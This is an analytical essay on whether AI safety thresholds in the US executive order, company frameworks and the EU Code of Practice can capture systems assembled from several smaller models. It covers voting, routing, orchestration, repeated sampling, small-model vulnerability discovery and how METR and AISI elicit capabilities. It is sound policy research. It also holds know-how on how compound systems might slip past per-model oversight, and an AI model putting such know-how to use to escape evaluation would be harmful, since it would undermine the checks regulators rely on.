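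The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Its section on frontier models doesn't mention systems, tools or scaffolds. Alston & Bird, in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, expects the benchmark and the voluntary framework to decide what "covered frontier model" means in practice. Which models are covered therefore depends heavily on the test design. The wording would permit the NSA to test a bare model, or to give it attack software and a team of other models to direct. Because the process is classified, outsiders may never learn which the NSA chose.

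Even a generous test configuration would leave out most people who build systems from other companies' models, because the framework is for developers with an unreleased model. Someone who connects twelve already available models has no model under development, so there is no model release for the government to act before.

Another part of the same order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, specifically including the use of AI agents to access data unlawfully. This applies regardless of how the AI system was built, since an attacker who uses twelve small models commits the same crime as one who uses a single large model. But prosecutors can usually act only after an attack or an attempted one, whereas a capability threshold is meant to prompt precautions earlier.

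### The companies' own thresholds

The leading AI companies mostly define their thresholds by describing a dangerous ability rather than setting a fixed score. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI has since changed models several times, but the GPT-6.2 system card still includes assessments of biological threats, cyber threats and AI self-improvement, according to the contents listed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

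Some of the framework's wording covers more than a model's weights. At the higher "Critical" level, one biology definition concerns a model that can create a biological threat without human help when connected to tools and laboratory equipment, and one cyber definition refers to a model with tools. The framework also applies to any "agentic system" that substantially advances the capability frontier, even if OpenAI uses it only internally. If OpenAI built the twelve-model assistant and found it much more capable than anything the company had assessed before, the framework would apply to the assistant as a whole.

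Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and help with novel ones. The lower threshold concerns significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. An older version of its policy, from October 2024, also called for a new assessment once six months' worth of post-training improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no precise way to measure how much these methods add.

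Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if it helps people with low or medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company says it tries to test models with suitable scaffolding, so that the results also reflect the systems people are likely to build with them.

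These policies address systems more directly than the executive order does, but each binds only the company that wrote it. California's SB 53 adds some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but a builder that has never trained a frontier model doesn't need a framework. Google DeepMind can anticipate what others might build with its model, but it can't use its framework to make them test the result.

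The first premise of the argument is only partly true for capability thresholds. The measured capability need not belong to one model, and the European and company rules leave room for testers to include tools and perhaps other models. However, the legal or policy consequences still apply mainly to one model and its developer. The clearest exception is OpenAI's clause on agentic systems, which covers only OpenAI's own deployments.

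### Scores and described abilities

A threshold defined by a described ability works better for assembled systems than one defined by a score, mainly because it changes how people treat a poor result. Suppose a rule sets its threshold at 80% on a named test with a named harness. A model that scores 70.3% is below the threshold, and its developer can ignore a better result from another harness. If the rule instead sets its threshold at significant help to a novice, the 70.3% is only one piece of evidence. If an ordinary novice could easily use the other harness, the better result matters more.

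The same reasoning applies to several models. A novice who gets a plan from one model, laboratory advice from a second and corrections from a third has received help, whichever model supplied most of it. A threshold that describes what the novice can achieve covers this case without a rule for adding up the models' scores. It doesn't determine how much of the help to attribute to each model, which matters when the policy is used to decide about a single release.

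Scores also become less useful quickly. ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, and by late November ARC Prize's table had six entries above 80%. A threshold set at 80% would have covered no model at the start and a group of leading models eight months later. Near 100%, the test hardly separates models. A description such as "meaningful help to a novice" has no maximum score, although the tests people use as evidence for it do.

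A high score may also have little to do with how dangerous a model is. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the older puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize lists Reflection's Beam 1.0 at 23.5%, though the two results may come from different sets of puzzles. A tiny model that solves puzzles can beat a much broader model on a narrow test and still be useless for almost all other tasks, including harmful ones.

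Thresholds that describe an ability also have a serious weakness, because somebody has to judge whether a model has that ability. Words like "meaningful", "significant" and "severe" are open to interpretation, and under the company policies the judge is usually the company that wants to release the model. If the threshold is a test score instead, a company whose model falls below it can cite the result, and outsiders can rerun the test.

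### Why rules still classify one model at a time

ARC Prize's defence of its standard harness is also a good defence of per-model thresholds. Every model gets the same minimal interface, so differences in the results come mostly from the models. When OpenAI published its higher score for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, ARC Prize replied that official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the two disagreed about whether ARC Prize had tested the model through an older interface that lacked some features. ARC Prize now reports and labels both kinds of result.

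In that dispute the developer wanted the higher number. Under a legal threshold it would often want the lower one, and if it could choose the harness, it could leave out the memory or tools that its customers use. A fixed public harness prevents this. It also lets the developer find out before release whether the model crosses the threshold, while it can still add safeguards or keep the weights private.

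Testing one model also makes it clear that its developer is the one who has to act. A model can be combined with others in practically endless ways, many of them involving models that don't exist yet. No test before release could cover every combination, and it would be unreasonable to hold the developer responsible for all of them.

A regulator could keep the standard harness and lower the threshold to allow for what it misses, but a margin that works for the four models in the table could fail for the next, since their gaps range from 16.5 to 47.7 points. If the worrying level were 80% with a good harness, a threshold of 45% on the standard one would cover all four. At low reasoning effort, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard harness and 98% with the adapter, so a margin based on the table would have been too small.

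A lower threshold also does not identify who built a system. In the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, the winning entry, from a group called Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, although the competition had its own conditions and strict computing limits. Faisal notes that the winning entries are open source and run offline. The score is for the whole entry, including any software Tufa Labs put around its models, and anyone can now download and change that entry. A per-model rule would require tests of each model inside such an entry and precautions from the model's developer, but it would require nothing of the group that assembled the entry.

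## When a system is more capable than its best part

A group that assembles other people's models has few duties under per-model thresholds. This matters only if the assembled system can do things its parts can't. It often can when wrong answers are easy to detect or the work divides into separate jobs, but on other tasks a team of models frequently does worse than one model. A small model run many times has matched the large reasoning models of early 2025 in competition mathematics, and cheap models in a good scaffold have rediscovered most of a set of real software flaws. None of the experiments below shows small models matching a current frontier model at a complete dangerous task.

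### Inference, systems and asset gains

Goemans and colleagues divide the capability people add to a finished model into three kinds. Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model runs. Systems gain comes from tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds that coordinate several agents, and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Asset gain comes from things few people have, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws or military hardware. Robot bodies, models that keep learning after release, and the effects of mass deployment may add other gains later.

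Asset gain has little to do with combining models, but systems gain and inference gain are hard to separate. The twelve-model assistant from the earlier example has a systems gain because the specialists can do things that the orchestrator can't. It probably has an inference gain too, since twelve models usually use more computing power on a task than one. A team may therefore beat a single model because it used more computing power. In a fair experiment, the single model gets as much computing power as the team.

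The third premise also requires every part to be below the threshold. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training compute, but for an open-weight model, the parameter count shows roughly whether it could have reached the threshold. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 4 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP only after training on more than 400 trillion tokens, far more than is normal for a model of that size.

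### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 5% of independent tries has a 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. It needs 32 tries to pass a threshold of 80%. Ten tries give 40%, twenty give 64% and forty give 87%, so each doubling over this range adds about the same amount. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a similar pattern from a mathematical model of reasoning as a search through learned skills, in which accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of the compute used.

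The 92% is useful only to someone who can tell which answer is right. Choosing one of the 50 answers at random brings the success rate back to 5%. Even a fairly good checker may not be enough. If it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, out of 1,000 answers it accepts 50 right ones and about 48 wrong ones. A builder who takes the first accepted answer will be right only about half the time. Proof checkers and thorough software tests make far fewer mistakes. For a laboratory plan, the only reliable check may be to do the experiment, which makes 50 attempts slow and expensive.

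Real attempts are also less independent than the formula assumes. A model with an average success rate of 5% might have a 10% chance of solving each problem in one half of the set and no chance of solving the rest. Fifty tries would then solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, for a total of about 50% instead of 92%.

*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gets part of the gain without an outside checker. In the main experiment, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, writes 16 solutions to a problem. It then writes 16 new ones, each after reading four of the old ones and a request to improve on them. After ten rounds, the program picks one of the final solutions at random. The method can work even when most of the first solutions are wrong, because a wrong solution may contain correct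 steps that the model can reuse.

| Test | One answer | Majority vote | Recursive self-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 43.9% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.2% | 35.0% | 47.6% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 49.6% | not tested | 56.7% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 41.9% | 48.2% | 47.4% |

The majority vote also used 160 solutions per problem, so it shows how much of the gain came from generating more solutions. Voting accounts for 24 of the 29 points gained on AIME but only 8 of the 20 on HMMT, where the rest comes from recombining solutions. The gain on SuperGPQA is small, perhaps because rereading solutions can't supply facts the model never learned.

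With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model roughly equalled two much stronger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini at its high setting. Every call went to that one model, which was trained with well below 10^25 FLOP, so no frontier model helped solve the problems. However, the two mathematics tests have only 30 problems each, and nobody bases a safety threshold on competition mathematics.

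The comparison was also one-sided, because DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did not get the same help. Stronger models benefit from it too. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose from 37.8% to 59.3% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 when Venkatraman and colleagues applied the method. Whether this matters depends on the threshold. If the threshold is a fixed level of ability, a small model that reaches it is a concern even if a larger model could go further. But the EU's test for high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a method that improves all models may leave the small one as far behind as before.

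### Voting

Voting replaces the checker with a count. If five models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right with probability

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

If all five models always make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, so the four extra models don't improve accuracy. If the models all give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the other half, the majority is right 77% of the time.

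Voting can also reduce accuracy. If five independent models are each right 40% of the time, a majority of them will be right only 32% of the time. Voting helps most on tasks that the models can usually do already. Models below a safety threshold would mostly fail at the tasks the threshold is meant to cover, so voting would not help them on yes-or-no questions. When there are more possible answers, a correct minority can still win if the wrong votes are spread over many options.

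In practice, wrong votes tend to gather on one option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A builder who picks the most accurate models available therefore tends to pick models with similar errors.

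In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a checker that always picked out a correct answer when there was one would have scored about 14 percentage points higher than the vote. The 98.4% figure doesn't show that the models knew that many of the answers between them, because if the questions had four options each, at least one of fifteen random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

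### Routing and orchestration

Suppose a test covers two subjects equally, and each of two specialists scores 90 in its own subject and 40 in the other. Each averages 65. If a router sends a question to the right specialist with probability q, the system's average score is

90q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 50q

A router that is right 80% of the time gives the system an average score of 80, which passes a threshold of 75 that neither specialist passes alone. A router that guesses at random is right half the time and gives an average of 65, so the gain comes entirely from recognising which specialist to use. The system passes 75 once the router is right more than 70% of the time.

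This example depends on applying the threshold to an average score. If a regulator applied the threshold of 75 to each subject separately, each specialist would exceed it in its own subject, and testing the specialists would be enough. Routing is therefore a bigger problem for thresholds based on broad scores than for those based on one dangerous ability.

An orchestrator can also combine the work of several models on one question. The 8-billion-parameter orchestrator from *ToolOrchestra* scored 37.1% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5 with search and code tools. Averaged over this test and a second one, the orchestrated system cost 9.2 cents per question, compared with 30.2 cents for GPT-5.

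But GPT-5 was one of the models that the orchestrator could call. Before NVIDIA trained it as the orchestrator, Qwen3-8B scored 4.7% with basic tools and 30.6% when it could also call GPT-5 and other models. Access to other models added about 26 points, and training added another 6.5.

NVIDIA also tested the trained orchestrator, with its weights unchanged, using a different set of workers that included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5. The system's score fell to 22.0%, while Claude Opus 4.1 with basic tools scored 19.8%. In both cases, the system scored about two points higher than a frontier model it could call. This modestly supports the second premise, but it doesn't support the third, because a frontier model was available for the hard questions and the score depended heavily on which one.

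Adding models can also lower the score. GPT-5's score fell from 35.1% to 21.2% when it could delegate to other models as well as use tools. It delegated most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini.

### Chained steps and divided work

If a task has twelve steps and a system has a 95% chance of completing each one, its chance of completing all twelve is 0.95^12, or 54%. To reach 80% overall, it would need about 98% on every step. If the system can recognise a failed step and retry it once, its success rate per step rises to 99.75% and its overall rate to 97%.

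By the same arithmetic, a specialist could add a great deal. Suppose a general model succeeds 95% of the time on each of eleven steps but only 5% of the time on the twelfth. Alone, it completes the task 0.95^11 × 0.05, or 2.8%, of the time. Adding a specialist that does the twelfth step 95% of the time raises this to 54%. The specialist might be useless at the other eleven steps and so score close to zero alone. Two models that look harmless in separate tests can therefore form a system that succeeds more than half the time, as long as they fail at different steps and someone can divide the task between them.

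Real teams lose some of this gain by passing work between models. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, measured this loss. It tested nine commercial models on six kinds of task, with each model working either as a single agent or in one of four kinds of team. The 260 combinations had the same tools and prompts, and a single agent had the same total reasoning budget as a team.

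The average success rate on financial analysis rose from 34.9% for one agent to 63.1% for a team with an orchestrator, a relative gain of 81%. The work was easy to divide. One agent could read the news, another the company's filings and a third the material on its operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings.

On a planning test set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Teams whose agents didn't communicate did worst, succeeding 17.0% of the time compared with 56.8% for a single agent. An efficient single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the item. A team with an orchestrator split these short steps among different agents and had one of them check an inventory that all of them could already see. Across all six kinds of task, using a team reduced performance by a relative average of 0.3%.

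Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams of agents generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, one agent averaged 52% and all four kinds of team did slightly worse. The 45% mark is only a rough guide, since the statistical formula behind it explains about 37% of the variation in the results. If this pattern holds more widely, weaker models would gain more from teamwork than stronger ones, which would narrow the gap between them.

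The equal budgets isolate the effect of teamwork, but they are less useful for judging thresholds because a builder with more money can exceed them. A team with an orchestrator took almost four times as many reasoning turns as a single agent, and with a fixed budget each agent in a large team had little left for its own work. The same teams might do better with a larger budget.

The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among the strongest available at the time, and most teams were copies of one model. The financial result supports the second premise for work that divides well, but it doesn't support the third. In a smaller web research trial with 13 mixed teams, those with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 points below teams using only the stronger model, while those without one gained 2 points. Weak members mostly held the strong ones back, at least when none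 of them had a specialty.

### Small models and software flaws

Finding software flaws suits combined systems unusually well because a tester can often confirm a flaw by making the program crash, and a scanner can examine thousands of files separately. It is also part of an ability that safety thresholds are meant to detect, so this work tests the third premise most directly.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Within days, AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, argued that much cheaper models could do much of this work. Its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that all eight models it tried had detected Anthropic's showcase flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

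*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that AISLE gave these models a great deal of help by telling them which code to examine and hinting at the kind of flaw to look for. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is a much smaller task than finding it in a whole operating system, so AISLE had already done the step that small models might find hardest.

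AISLE's next attempt was closer to a real search. *System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, reports that AISLE used a simple scanner with the small model GPT-5.4 nano to find the same flaw for under $100. clearbluejar then ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a rerun cast doubt on that result. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes another reproduction, in which open-weight models on one consumer graphics card found the flaw but raised so many false alarms that it was hard to pick out. The builder had to add a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code.

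In July, a larger test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), measured whether ten small or cheap models could rediscover 95 real flaws that AISLE's system had found. Each model used the same scaffold and made eight passes over the code, four of them with a short security briefing that a model had prepared. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws in four passes, whether or not it had the briefing. One pass from each of the four leading models found 68 on average. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 for $66, while four passes by GPT-5.6 luna cost $128.

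Mixing models therefore helped, but repetition and the scaffold probably mattered more. On average, one pass found 68% of what four passes found. If that ratio holds for GPT-5.6 luna, one pass finds about 44 flaws. Four independent passes at that rate would find about 87, but the model's four actual passes found 65. Much of the shortfall arises because a model finds some flaws easily on every pass and almost never finds others.

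Five of the ten models have open weights and use between 3 and 13 billion parameters per token. Even the largest of them would need about 130 trillion tokens of training to reach 10^25 FLOP, so all five are probably below the European threshold. The best of the five, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found 62 flaws on its own in its four passes with the briefing. The developers don't disclose the sizes of the other five. The only larger model in the study judged the results and didn't take part in the search.

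The search was still easier than a real one, because the scanner received the names of the files that contained each flaw. An AI system had already found every flaw in the set, so the set leaves out flaws that such systems can't find. The flaws were also public, so some may have been in the models' training data. Simecek and colleagues, all of whom worked for or with AISLE, didn't test a frontier model as a detector, so these results don't show whether 70 flaws is close to what a frontier model would find. In software written in C, which includes much of the internet's basic infrastructure, the typical model found only 31% of the flaws.

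De Wachter and colleagues' system searched more than 4,000 open-source projects on three desktop-class machines, without a list of files to start from. Ordinary programs first looked for risky patterns in the code and for old security fixes that had repaired a mistake in one place but left a similar one elsewhere. A model with about 4 billion parameters then ranked the suspect functions, and stronger AI agents and human reviewers checked them. The campaign confirmed 187 flaws, 160 of which were of high or critical severity in the worst case.

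On its own, the small model was weak at judging code. Given one vulnerable function and one harmless one, it gave the vulnerable one the higher score 73% of the time. When the harmless function was the repaired version of the vulnerable one, the rate fell to 56%, barely better than chance. In a test on 75 known flaws, its ranking put the relevant function among the first 25 in 21% of cases, compared with about 15% for a random order. Most of the search therefore depended on ordinary software written by people who know where flaws usually occur.

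No frontier model took part in the search, but this is not a clear case for the third premise either, because the stronger agents and the reviewers decided which candidates were real, and De Wachter and colleagues did not evaluate that stage. The result also can't be compared with a frontier model's. OpenAI reported that one of its specialised models had confirmed and patched 948 flaws in the Linux kernel for about $1,280 each, but that was a different search with a different goal. The campaign does show a limit of any rule that adds up models, because much of this system's ability came from code that contains no model.

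### Does the base model still set the limit?

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that tools and extra computing power can't take a system far beyond what its base model allows. They accept that many of the most impressive examples used models at or near the frontier. One is Google's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, which was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. If the frontier model remains the essential part, regulators can keep focusing on it.

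Several of the experiments support this objection. NVIDIA's orchestrator scored 15 points lower with a different set of workers. With recursive self-aggregation, the success rate approached but did not exceed the share of problems for which at least one candidate solution was right. In the HoF-Bench study, the ten models missed ten of the 95 flaws in all 80 passes. More passes might find a few of them, but a scaffold can't select or recombine an insight that no model produces.

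The objection is weaker for systems that combine different models, because no single base model sets the limit. In the twelve-step example, the general model limits the system to 2.8% until someone adds a specialist for the step it can't do. The system stays weak if every available model fails at the same step. The work on correlated errors suggests that this may be common among general-purpose models, which tend to make the same mistakes. Specialists trained on different material are less likely to all fail at the same step, but none of these experiments tested a team of specialists like the twelve-model assistant.

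Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can achieve dangerous results as widely available models improve, even if the best systems still depend on frontier models. People may also be able to misuse a combination of models that are each safe alone. Goemans and colleagues would keep the rules for models and add others. For a threshold at a fixed level of ability, they are right to focus on how many people can build a system that is dangerous enough, rather than on the most capable system anyone can build. But their reply doesn't establish that models below the threshold can reach that level when combined. The experiments show large gains in competition mathematics and in parts of the search for software flaws. These fall short of a complete attack or practical help with a weapon.

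They also expect complex systems to gain more as base models improve, and simple tools to add less. Kim, Gu and colleagues found the opposite for teams of agents, which helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. The two views may be compatible, because a fixed test leaves a strong model little room to improve, while a strong model in a complex system may attempt tasks that no such test includes.

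In any case, the third premise becomes more likely to hold over time, because a compute threshold stays fixed while training methods improve. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. If that continued for two years, a new model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP would match one trained today with between 3.6×10^25 and 3.2×10^26 FLOP. Every model in a system built from such models would still be below the European threshold.

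## Which configuration an evaluator should assume

An evaluator who tests the code-writing model from the twelve-model assistant has to decide what setup to test it in. The model may be harmless alone but harmful with a good scaffold, the other eleven models and fifty attempts at each task. Nobody can test every setup a builder might try, so a testing standard has to specify how much skill, money and outside help the evaluator should assume the builder has.

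### Seven possible standards

The standards below run from the mildest to the most severe.

| Standard | What the evaluator tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The weights, with a plain prompt or a very simple scaffold | Low |
| Developer's product | The model with the tools, memory and other models that its developer sells | Low, since the product exists |
| Expected uses | Set-ups that builders already use with similar models | Moderate, since someone has to find out what builders do |
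| Defined actor | Whatever a person or group with a stated skill, budget and time could build | High, but the stated budget limits it |
| Best known system | The strongest published set-up, adapted to this model | High, since each model needs its own tuning |
| Best foreseeable system | The same, with a safety margin for later improvements | Slightly higher, since it also needs a forecast |
| Any available partner | The model joined to every other model on the market | No practical limit |

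Testing the model alone makes models easy to compare and detects abilities that come from the weights, but it misses everything that tools, repetition and other models add. Even a model tested alone needs some scaffold for long tasks. One of the simplest, ReAct, lets the model take an action, shows it the result and repeats.

Testing the developer's product covers what most customers will use, but it misses what builders with other aims might make, and an open-weight model may have no product. The product also isn't always the strongest set-up. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, usually uses ReAct or a scaffold called Triframe, in which an adviser plans each step, several actors propose actions and several raters choose one. METR (2026) compared these with two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It measured each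 model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Companies design these products for a user who checks in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help even though the tests had no user to reply.

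A standard based on expected uses covers popular scaffolds and common combinations of models, but not set-ups that no one has tried before or that their builders keep secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media for new techniques.

Goemans and colleagues also describe the defined-actor standard, under which developers estimate what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. Developers increasingly use this standard because a model's maximum capability is too hard to determine. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, assumes a person with general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field, who can question a commercial model repeatedly but has no laboratory. For a compound system, the evaluator can choose partner models partly on factual grounds, by checking which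 ones such a person could obtain and afford. The standard does not cover anyone with more resources than the evaluator assumed. A fixed budget also buys more each year as prices fall, so the assumed actor gradually becomes more capable.

Testing the best known system covers published scaffolds, which any builder could copy, but misses private ones. It also takes a lot of work, since the best scaffold for one model may not suit another. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

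A safety margin allows for performance gains from techniques that builders may discover after the test. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. If that held for the code-writing model, which took 9×10^24 FLOP to train, it could perform like a model trained with 4.5×10^25 to 1.8×10^26 FLOP. Choosing the margin is difficult. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is promising for gains from inference compute but harder for gains from scaffolds and tools.

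Testing the model with any available partner would in principle cover every combination, but the score may then mostly reflect the partner's ability. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026), a small open orchestrator with access to a stronger model closed much of the gap in ability between the two.

### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed official standard is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. It explains how providers of systemic-risk models can meet their duties under the AI Act, including the duty to evaluate those models. Signing is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers can demonstrate compliance in other ways. CSET calls the chapter a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide.

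Recital (b) of the Code limits the chapter to providers of systemic-risk models and excludes AI systems. Under the same recital, those providers should consider the system architecture, other software that may incorporate the model and the computing power available when the model runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. The two parts are consistent if the first determines who has duties and the second determines what those providers must take into account.

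Appendix 3.2 contains the testing standard. A provider must use state-of-the-art techniques to bring out what the model can do, such as adjusting its inference compute, scaffold and tools. At a minimum, the provider must:

- match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in its own risk scenarios;
- match the expected use of the model, including equivalent scaffolds or tools.

For expected use, the provider must consider integrations that it or others plan for the model. It must also consider integrations that builders already use with similar models, if it knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. The Code therefore combines the defined-actor and expected-uses standards, and adds a safety margin that must allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test.

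Neither duty mentions other companies' models, so whether those models are covered depends on definitions elsewhere in the Code. Elicitation includes work to enhance a model's "affordances", meaning roughly what its circumstances allow it to do. Appendix 1 lists access to tools as an affordance and specifies that tools include other AI models and systems. On this reading, a provider whose risk scenario involves a criminal group using several companies' models would have to test its own model with some of the others. The Code also calls for interpretation in light of its purpose, which supports this broad reading.

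A provider could reply that Appendix 1 lists sources of risk, not test conditions. The provider also writes its own risk scenarios, so if the typical misuser in them is one person with one chatbot, it can match that person's abilities by testing one chatbot.

The duty to match expected use is harder to avoid once a combination is common. A provider that knows about orchestrators like *SciOrch*, which calls other companies' models, has to consider them unless it can rule out similar use of its own model. A company that runs its model on its own servers might manage this, but the developer of an open-weight model usually can't. On the more convincing reading, both duties cover foreseeable combinations with other companies' models but leave the provider wide discretion over which ones to test.

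The European Commission's Code requires providers to report to regulators how they elicited the model and what they assumed about its use in systems. They must update the report if the model's tools, inference compute or integrations change materially, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models. Appendix 3.4 suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests and enough computing power for long and repeated runs.

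None of this would apply to the twelve-model assistant. The Code uses "model" to mean a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and all twelve components are below that tier. Appendix 3.2 can therefore apply to a frontier model combined with smaller ones, but not to a system built only from sub-threshold models, as in the argument's third premise.

### Why nobody can test every combination

Suppose builders can choose from 200 open-weight models and use up to five at once. The number of possible teams is

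C(200,1) + C(200,2) + C(200,3) + C(200,4) + C(200,5) = 2,601,668,490

or about 2.6 billion, where C(200,k) is the number of ways to choose k models from 200. At one minute per team, testing them all would take nearly 5,000 years of machine time.

This figure counts only which models are in the team. If each member has a different role, such as planner or checker, there are about 306 billion arrangements, not counting different prompts, tools or orders in which the models exchange work. Each model added to the pool creates another 66 million possible teams.

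One minute is also far too short for a serious test. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours and that no model completed with a budget below 30 million tokens. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, giving each of the 2.6 billion teams one attempt with a 30-million-token budget would cost about $78 billion.

Most of these teams aren't worth testing, because they contain near-copies of the same model or weak models with no specialty. An evaluator could instead fill one role at a time, which takes only 1,000 tests for five roles with 200 candidates each. This assumes that the best model for a role is the best regardless of which models fill the other roles. But a model might write excellent code and still describe it so poorly that the orchestrator can't use it. The search may therefore find a dangerous team, but it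 can't rule one out.

### How METR and AISI test models

The two organisations have put more work into scaffolds and computing budgets than into combinations of different models. AISI's protocol recommends adjusting elicitation to the skill, knowledge and computing power of different malicious actors. It includes multi-agent set-ups, but describes them as several instances of one model that criticise or debate each other, so they contain no specialist models.

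AISI's evidence on computing budgets is much stronger. In March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks (*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*). AISI then tested frontier models at a range of budgets. About 8% of the tasks in its cyber suite needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. The length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

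A difference that large could easily determine whether a model crosses a threshold. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, includes a cyber threshold that a model crosses if, with proper elicitation, it solves half of the challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. If a company kept the eight-hour challenges but required a model to solve 80% of them, the best models AISI tested would be below the threshold at the smaller budget and well above it at the larger one.

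More compute doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, perhaps because the models had no way to check their work. METR also found little change in Opus 4.5's time horizon with Claude Code when it raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens. In a separate note, METR (2026) suggests that one raw score is enough if more spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to account for spending. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

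METR's guidelines for elicitation deal with failures that have little to do with ability. METR (2024) aims to measure what a model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, without making the evaluator carry out all of it. Evaluators develop their scaffold on practice tasks, then run the model on separate test tasks. They sort the failures into three groups:

- "Spurious" failures, such as a software bug or a refusal on ethical grounds, have an easy general fix. The evaluator repairs them or counts the run as a success.
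- "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to reduce them during practice but leaves them in the final score.
- "Tradeoffs" have an easy fix for one task that may cause trouble on others. The evaluator can fix them during the test or treat them like real failures after a reasonable effort in practice.

At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to do so. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

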